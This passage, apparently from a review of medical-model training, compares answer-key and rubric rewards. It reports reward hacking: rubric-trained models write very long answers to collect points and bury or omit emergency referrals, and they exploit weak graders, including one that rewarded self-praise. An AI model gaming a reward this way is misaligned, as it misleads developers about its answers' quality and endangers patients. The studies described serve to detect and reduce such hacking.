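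Most of the experiments in this section use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Each answer gets an "advantage", which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

**advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards**

Suppose a model answers the exam question about the nursing-home worker eight times and picks norovirus, the correct answer, twice. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two correct answers get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones about −0.58. If all eight answers are correct, every advantage is 0 and the question has no effect on training, even if half of the explanations recommend antibiotics.

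A reward like this neither measures nor penalizes completeness. Training on exam questions could therefore widen the gap between accuracy and completeness by raising accuracy, even if answers become no less complete. Warner and colleagues' run can't show whether this happens, because they tested the model on the same three kinds of task it was trained on.

The reward also ignores how the model reached its answer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (2026) points out that the right choice of medicine may depend on whether the model first checked the patient's kidney function, allergies and other drugs. A model that guessed correctly without these checks would earn the same reward as one that made them.

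### Rewarding a rubric score

In rubric-based reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores each practice answer against a rubric, and the score becomes the reward. The rest of the training procedure can stay the same. A developer can reward a model for recommending fluids, listing warning signs and asking about kidney disease, which an answer key doesn't cover.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025; ICLR 2026), a language model writes the rubric from the question and a reference answer. It sorts the criteria into essential, important, optional and "pitfall", and under its instructions, a response that leaves out something essential is invalid. But in the version that later studies treat as standard, the reward is a weighted sum, so such a response only loses points, which it can make up by meeting other criteria.

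The two kinds of reward can also be combined. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes an experiment in which combining answer-key and rubric rewards worked better than using either alone. For *HuatuoGPT-3* (2026), researchers built a training set from 10,000 hard exam questions and 10,000 open-ended tasks based on published case reports. So the claim that training rewards checkable answers at best describes only part of how developers now train medical models.

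### Experiments in which scores rose

Training with rubric rewards raises rubric scores. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applied the standard method to two small models, and HealthBench scores rose from 26.1 to 31.9 for Qwen3-4B and from 31.4 to 36.4 for Qwen3-8B. In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) reached 39.0 on HealthBench Hard with rubrics for 5,166 prompts, slightly above the 37.3 of an earlier system trained on 28,000.

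Writing a rubric for every practice question is expensive, so Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) tried to reuse criteria in *Health-SCORE*. They grouped the physicians' criteria from HealthBench's health data tasks by meaning and reduced them to 29 general ones, such as not inventing clinical information. For each prompt, a language model selects the criteria that apply, about 11 on average.

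Qwen3-8B scored 0.345 on health data tasks after this training. It scored 0.278 when the reward was a single criterion about following instructions, and 0.321 when a language model wrote a new rubric for each prompt. Selecting the criteria was essential, because the score was only 0.051 when all 29 applied to every prompt. One of the 29 is that the answer should provide a combination therapy, which would be bad advice for many patients.

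The test wasn't fully independent of the training. Yang and colleagues kept the test conversations out of training, but the 29 criteria seem to come from the rubrics of all 477 health data conversations, including those used for testing. (Experts checked 500 assignments of criteria to groups, which the paper describes as 10%. That implies a total of about 5,000, which matches 477 conversations with about 10.5 criteria each.) However, the method also gave the best results on a Chinese benchmark with separate rubrics, so this overlap can't explain the whole gain.

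For the larger Qwen3-32B, accuracy, completeness and instruction following all improved, while communication quality barely changed. Rewarding completeness evidently doesn't have to make a model less accurate. Answers also got shorter, from an average of 683 tokens before training to 364 after. In one example, a user asks the model to turn a few facts about a child's ear infection into a clinical note. The untrained model adds examination findings the user never mentioned and scores −0.25, while the trained model keeps to the facts provided and scores 0.82.

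### Gains without any training

Yang and colleagues also put the relevant criteria into GPT-5's instructions and left the model itself unchanged.

| Axis | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with the criteria in its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.737 | 0.776 |
| Accuracy | 0.644 | 0.686 |
| Completeness | 0.573 | 0.593 |
| Communication quality | 0.542 | 0.652 |
| Context awareness | 0.225 | 0.497 |

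GPT-5's context awareness score more than doubled. The model could evidently do much of what this axis requires, such as pointing out missing information, but often didn't until instructed to. In a similar experiment, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), a team led by Google, gave eight Gemini and GPT models RubricsTree, their set of more than 100 health criteria, as a handbook. Scores improved most on completeness and context awareness.

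If a sentence in the instructions can close much of the gap, training left the model with the ability but may have set a poor default. But GPT-5's completeness rose by only 0.02, so this explanation fits context awareness much better than completeness.

Giving a model the exact grading criteria raises its score far more than training it with a weak grader, but the result is less informative because the model is told what it will be graded on. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.75 on medical rubrics when given the criteria and 0.25 without them. Training with a weak grader raised the score without the criteria to 0.38 at most.

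### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* mainly shows that a rising rubric score can hide a large decline in answer quality. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions from RubricHub, a public collection in which each question has a rubric of about 20 to 30 criteria. They used the usual weighted sum as the reward, repeated the training three times and averaged the results. They then took two measurements on HealthBench, each with a maximum of 100.

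- *Coverage* is the score on the detailed criteria for each conversation. These aren't the criteria used in training, but they are the same kind.
- *Appropriateness* is the score on the consensus criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench, which the researchers kept out of training. They check whether the answer makes the right decision for this user, for example by stating an emergency referral clearly.

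Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0 and MedQA accuracy fell by 2.6 points. For the larger Qwen3-8B, appropriateness fell further, from 62.5 to 29.5, but MedQA accuracy fell by only 0.2 points.

In a repeat of the 4B experiment, most of the decline in appropriateness came early, with the score falling from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 of 300 training steps. A developer who monitored only the reward would have missed this decline.

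The trained model's responses averaged 11,700 characters, up from 3,000 before training. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the model replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria. One requires an emergency referral that is concise and direct enough not to distract the user from seeking care. The other requires the model to ask for the facts that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or to give advice for each likely situation.

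The researchers also looked at the reward before any training, by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scoring them again.

| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 |
| Reword the answer without changing its meaning | +1.1 |
| Recommend a risky test the patient doesn't need | +0.3 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 |

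An answer that drops its key advice and mentions one more item would score about 6 points higher. Mentioning things is also easier for a small model than deciding how urgent a case is, so training is likely to push the model toward mentioning more items.

### Whether length, the grader or the data explains the loss

The researchers changed one part of the experiment at a time to see which change would restore appropriateness. In this table, "drift penalty" means a deduction for moving too far from the original model's behaviour (a KL penalty).

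| Training for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria worth three times as much | 32.0 | 25.3 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong drift penalty | 28.4 | 49.3 | 4,100 |

Halving the limit made answers 42% shorter but raised appropriateness by only 1.1 points, so the researchers conclude that length is not the cause. But the shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

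The strong drift penalty kept answers close to their original length and preserved most of their appropriateness, but the model learned much less. Length may therefore matter more than the researchers acknowledge, at least up to a few thousand characters.

Appropriateness fell after training whichever model graded the answers, but the size of the fall varied. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the answers for the main results, and a different model graded answers during training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with physicians' verdicts on the consensus criteria at a macro F1 of 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician. With GPT-5.6-luna, from a different developer, as the grader, appropriateness fell from 33.7 to 14.4. With a grader related to the one that gave the rewards, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Two of the graders also compared whole answers without a rubric. Among pairs where they had a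 clear preference, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 66% and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%.

The training questions and rubrics don't appear to have been the problem either. RubricHub includes example answers, each the highest-scoring of six under the rubric, and the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate them. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, and the HealthBench score rose to 35.1, about as much as with any of the reinforcement learning methods. MedQA fell by 5.7 points. Still, using a rubric to pick good examples seems much safer than training the model to maximize its rubric score.

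### How a sum hides a missing emergency

The researchers blame additive scoring. For example, if a rubric gave 10 points for telling the user to get urgent care and 2 points for each of ten minor criteria, a response could omit the urgent care advice and still score 20 out of 30.

An answer that meets every minor criterion but never mentions urgent care scores 20/30, while one that recommends urgent care and meets three minor criteria scores 16/30. If a model writes both answers in training, GRPO will push it towards the higher-scoring one, even though that answer could lead a patient with an emergency to stay at home.

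Now suppose the designer puts the urgent-care criterion and those three minor ones in a group worth 16 points, and the other seven in a group worth 14. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group.

| Answer | Sum of criteria | All-or-nothing groups |
|---|---|---|
| Every minor criterion, no urgent care | 20/30 | 14/30 |
| Urgent care and three minor criteria | 16/30 | 16/30 |

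The order reverses only because the second answer happens to meet the right three minor criteria. If it met three from the other group instead, it would complete neither group and score 0, while the dangerous answer would still score 14. Grouping helps only when the criteria in each group belong together.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes one such method, ProRubric. Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a consultation, rewrites each group as a short description, and adds a condition that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care.

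One of the practice questions comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original rubric has 32 criteria worth 233 points. It gives 10 points for listing urgent warning signs and 8 for repeating the user's statement that the pain came after a car accident. ProRubric turns these criteria into four groups.

| Group | Points |
|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 |
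| Possible causes | 118 |
| Expected examinations and tests | 36 |
| Clear communication | 20 |

ProRubric still adds the group scores together, so an answer that fails the emergency group can get 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. ProRubric makes it harder, but not impossible, to compensate for a missed emergency with points from other groups. GAPS is much stricter because it sets the score to zero after one critical error.

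### What grouping recovers

With ProRubric, Qwen3-4B scored 35.0 for coverage and 36.8 for appropriateness, and its MedQA score was almost the same as before training. ProRubric beat the weighted sum on both free-text measures, but the model's appropriateness score was still 17 points lower than before training. Its answers averaged 9,800 characters. The researchers describe the result as a trade-off, since the untrained model gives cautious answers that fail most of the detailed criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote ProRubric's groups and graded the results, which could have favoured the method. However, in a single run with groups from another model, appropriateness changed by less than 2 points.

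| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Original criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole checklist | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
| ProRubric with a moderate drift penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 |

Grouping the original criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost with the weighted sum. This is the best evidence that the way criterion scores are combined matters, because the training questions and criteria stayed the same.

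The all-or-nothing rule doesn't seem to be what helps, though. Partial credit worked about as well, and so did asking the grader to read the whole checklist and give one score from 1 to 10. That last method needs no groups at all, so a developer might reasonably try it first. (It differs from holistic judging, which did badly on LiveMedBench, because the grader has the case-specific criteria in front of it.)

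The moderate drift penalty preserved far more appropriateness than ProRubric alone but lost some coverage. Which model is better depends on how much a patient gains from the extra advice, which neither score measures.

Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, trained models on one HealthBench axis at a time instead of on the sum of the axis scores. They argue that a sum lets a model offset failures on a hard axis, such as accuracy, with gains on an easy one, such as completeness. Compared with training on the sum, their method raised total scores from 0.690 to 0.716 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.762 to 0.788 for Qwen3-14B. These gains are modest, and total scores don't show whether accuracy improved.

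Lan and colleagues treat completeness as the easy axis, although the models tested on LiveMedBench failed on completeness more often than on accuracy. Completeness scores can be low and still be easy to raise, because a model can meet more of the criteria just by writing more.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* had already reported a similar reversal in May 2026, but explained it differently. Researchers at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with a strong grader, then had three leading models compare its answers with those of the untrained model. These judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't.

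The judges also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on separate qualities, without seeing the rubric.

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

This experiment provides the most direct evidence here on the link between rewards and axes. Rubric training made answers more complete but less accurate, the opposite of the pattern on LiveMedBench. On HealthBench questions, completeness also rose and factual correctness also fell, but by smaller amounts (+0.84 and −0.42).

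The team attributes this result to rubrics that leave too much out. In a sample of nearly 13,000 criteria, 90.2% of the points reward an answer for including something, and only 8.6% depend on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric can list the facts an answer should mention, but it can't list every way the answer could be false, too long or irrelevant. During training, the share of inclusion criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Longer answers also contained more false claims. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations, and they trained each version of the model only once.

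A weak grader gives more mistaken rewards. When GPT-4o-mini was the grader, the share of newly rewarded criteria that all three judges rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. About a third of the mistaken rewards in the study went to answers that met only part of a criterion with several requirements. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately induced reward hacking in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Training on HealthBench rubrics raised Qwen3-4B's score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with a grader that also rewarded self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

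*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* rejects missing criteria as the main explanation, because regrouping the same criteria reduced the loss. But other results in the paper support the Scale AI team. One experiment gave every rubric an extra criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as regrouping did. Adding the same criterion to ProRubric raised its score from 36.8 to 43.1, so the two remedies seem to work partly independently.

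Tripling the weight of the critical criteria in the real experiment didn't help at all, which supports the same conclusion. In the invented rubric, by contrast, making urgent care worth 30 points would be enough to rank the safer answer first, with 36/50 against 20/50. One likely reason for the difference is that the trained model often includes the critical advice but buries it. An answer that mentions urgent care in its twentieth paragraph can earn all 30 points if no criterion covers where the advice should go.

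A weighted sum does not always do harm. In the same study, a model trained on writing tasks with a weighted sum gained 16 points on a more general measure of appropriateness. In medicine, Zhang and colleagues used weighted criteria from RubricsTree to train three small Qwen models on HealthBench's consensus subset, and test scores rose by 40% to 67% relative to their starting values. Their reward uses different criteria and counts only those relevant to each question, so the contrast with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* probably has more than one cause.

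### Applying the results to leading models

These experiments show that changing the reward can change which qualities an answer has, which supports the general idea behind Yan and colleagues' inference but doesn't test the inference itself. To test it, researchers would need to train copies of one model on exam answers, rubric scores and a mixture of the two, then compare accuracy and completeness before and after. If the exam-trained copy gained accuracy but not completeness, the inference would look much stronger. If the model already had the same gap before this training, the cause would have to lie earlier, perhaps in the text it first learned from, or in the rubric.

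*HuatuoGPT-3* has the right mix of training questions to test whether gains on one HealthBench axis come at another's expense. The paper evaluates on both exam benchmarks and HealthBench, but it reports HealthBench as a total score, which can't show such a trade-off.

The models trained in these experiments are also small. The largest has 32 billion parameters, and the detailed results on appropriateness come from models with 4 and 8 billion. A stronger model may not need to pad its answers, because it can meet the difficult criteria too. But the Scale AI team found that models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited a weak grader to about the same extent, so size alone may not solve the problem.

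Automated graders produced nearly all of the scores, including those for appropriateness. Clinicians would be better judges of whether a long answer to a worried parent is worse than a short one, and by how much. The experiments on appropriateness also used single replies, so a model that asked one good question and waited could not benefit from the answer.

Developers of leading models publish little about which rewards they use or in what proportions. GPT-5.2's training may have included exam questions, rubrics, human ratings and penalties for length, and many mixtures of these could have produced its error rates on LiveMedBench. On HealthBench Professional, seven of the ten leading models did better on completeness than on accuracy. By Yan and colleagues' reasoning, that would mean developers now prioritise completeness over facts in training. Some may, but these scores are no better evidence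 of that than the LiveMedBench scores were that developers prioritised facts over completeness.
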